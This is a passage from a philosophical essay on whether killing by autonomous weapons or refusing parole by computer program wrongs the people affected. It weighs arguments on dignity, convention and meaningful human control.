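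This avoids the category-mistake reply if the disrespect is supposed to come from the officer who sends the weapon, rather than from the weapon itself. An officer can hold people in contempt, but a weapon can't, so it would be a mistake to resent the weapon's attitude. We would still need to know what is disrespectful about sending the weapon, since the officer may have thought hard about the people it will kill.

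Even if nobody decides on the particular victim of an autonomous weapon, the same is true of much ordinary warfare. Gunners who shell a wood where enemy troops are hiding don't choose which of them to kill, and the shells don't act on reasons either. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon into the same wood can at least restrict the attack to people who are armed and not surrendering. *Robots and respect*, a published reply to Sparrow's paper of the same name, calls the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". It adds that sending autonomous weapons instead of soldiers fits our ordinary idea of respect if an army can expect to kill fewer civilians that way.

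The comparison with artillery is awkward for Semler as well. Purves and colleagues had objected that a bullet that chose its targets would be very different from an ordinary one. Semler replies that a hurricane is more complex than a gust of wind but still isn't an agent, and that the same is true of autonomous weapons. That seems right, but it puts the weapon in the same category as an artillery shell. She could say that a soldier used to choose between individuals and now nobody does. But replacing riflemen with artillery would also remove that choice, and few people would object to artillery for that reason.

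Simpson and Müller think the feeling of disrespect will fade. Shoppers were reluctant to use self-checkout machines at first but soon got used to them, and artillery no longer seems dishonourable except to people nostalgic for medieval chivalry. Nagel noted that convention partly determines what counts as an insult. If the killers are the people who send the robots, Sparrow's case also rests on convention.

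But getting used to something doesn't always make it acceptable. Crowds once enjoyed public hangings, but their enjoyment didn't make the hangings less degrading to the person being hanged. Convention can determine whether a computer-generated letter is rude, so if every prisoner gets one, Ruth has no reason to take hers as an insult. But if she is owed a hearing, she is still owed one even when people no longer expect it.

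MacIntosh attacks the appeal to dignity more directly. Even if it is bad in itself to be killed by a robot, he says, that doesn't mean we should never use one. Pain is bad in itself, but we should still grab a hot doorknob to escape a burning building. He thinks people whose village was about to fall to the Islamic State would rightly switch on an automatic sentry gun, and that someone facing a slow beheading would prefer a quick death from a machine. These cases show that other things can outweigh dignity, but Sparrow's allies can agree with that, because the alternatives in these cases are so terrible.

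MacIntosh also asks why we should mind being harmed by a machine if we don't mind being helped by one. Someone dying of thirst would happily drink water dropped by a drone. But killing him, unlike giving him water, requires a justification, and perhaps he is entitled to have someone consider that justification.

MacIntosh's more troubling examples suggest that human attention may not be so dignified. A person killed by another may see that his killer could take pity on him and won't. A machine doesn't look at him with contempt, and MacIntosh thinks this could make death more bearable, like death in a natural disaster. In another example, someone has to stop a small group of people in a room to save many others. He could throw in a grenade or, if he could move at superhuman speed, push the shrapnel into each person by hand, choosing who got the large pieces that kill and who got the small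 ones that only wound. The injuries would be the same, but doing it by hand seems much worse.

MacIntosh thinks the case would be different if the killer knew something relevant about each person, for instance that one was a psychopath and another would never hurt anybody again. Parole decisions are nearly always made with that kind of knowledge. Ruth wants a decision that takes account of what she has done since the fire, and a program can provide one. If she also wants somebody to look her in the eye, she risks being looked at with contempt.

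### Doing through a machine what a person may not do

If machines aren't moral agents, perhaps the moral rules for agents don't apply to them. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, in a chapter summarised in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0*, argue that an ethics for robots ought to be consequentialist, so that only results count. According to Semler (2025), they deny that robots are moral agents because robots lack conscious experience and so can't have the necessary mental capacities. Many people believe that some acts, such as framing an innocent man to prevent a riot, are wrong even when they have the best results. If such prohibitions apply only to agents, a robot should sometimes do what it would be wrong for a person to do.

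Suppose that Tom, another prisoner, is safe to release, but people in his home town hate him and would probably attack several of his relatives if he came back. It would be unjust of the board to keep him in prison to appease them. The program can't do wrong, and if only results count, it should refuse him. But if, as Streumer argues, it makes no sense to tell something what it ought to do when it can't respond to reasons, "should" can mean only that refusing Tom would have better results. The board still has to decide whether to use a program that would refuse him.

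Talbot, Jenkins and Purves recognize this, and add that even if robots should behave in this way, it may be wrong for people to create them. In Tom's case that seems clearly right. If the board may not keep him locked up to appease a mob, it can't make this acceptable by buying a machine that does it. The category-mistake reply doesn't undermine their position, because they already accept that machines are not moral agents. But their objection is to what the machine would do to Tom, so it doesn't apply to the program that refused Ruth, since a conscientious board would have treated her the same way.

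### A good machine or a bad board

Some critics of autonomous weapons demand "meaningful human control" over them. MacIntosh cares more about whether a decision is right than about who or what makes it, so he would ask for meaningful *moral* control instead. Even with landmines, he says, the objection is that armies lay them without any plan for disarming them when the war ends, not that no human is there when they explode.

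His view is most persuasive when people make worse decisions than the machine. Suppose the old parole board would have refused a third prisoner, Sam, because one member disliked his manner, and the program would release him. Anyone who thinks the board must decide for itself has to tell Sam that he will stay in prison so that a person can make the decision. Semler can reply that Sam will at least be able to complain that the board wronged him, but Sam would presumably prefer to be released.

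So if people have a claim to a decision by someone who can act for reasons, it can't be absolute. Semler thinks it depends on the context whether delegating a decision is wrong, and Skerker and colleagues say they haven't argued conclusively against using autonomous weapons in every case. The claim is also easier to satisfy in some jobs than in others. A parole board can release everyone the program would release and give everyone else a hearing, which would take the board some extra time. An officer who had to approve every shot would slow the weapon down, and MacIntosh argues that more of the wrong people would then die. If she had three seconds to approve each shot, she would have no time to consider anybody's life, and the people targeted would get little more from her than Ruth got from a board that never opened her file.
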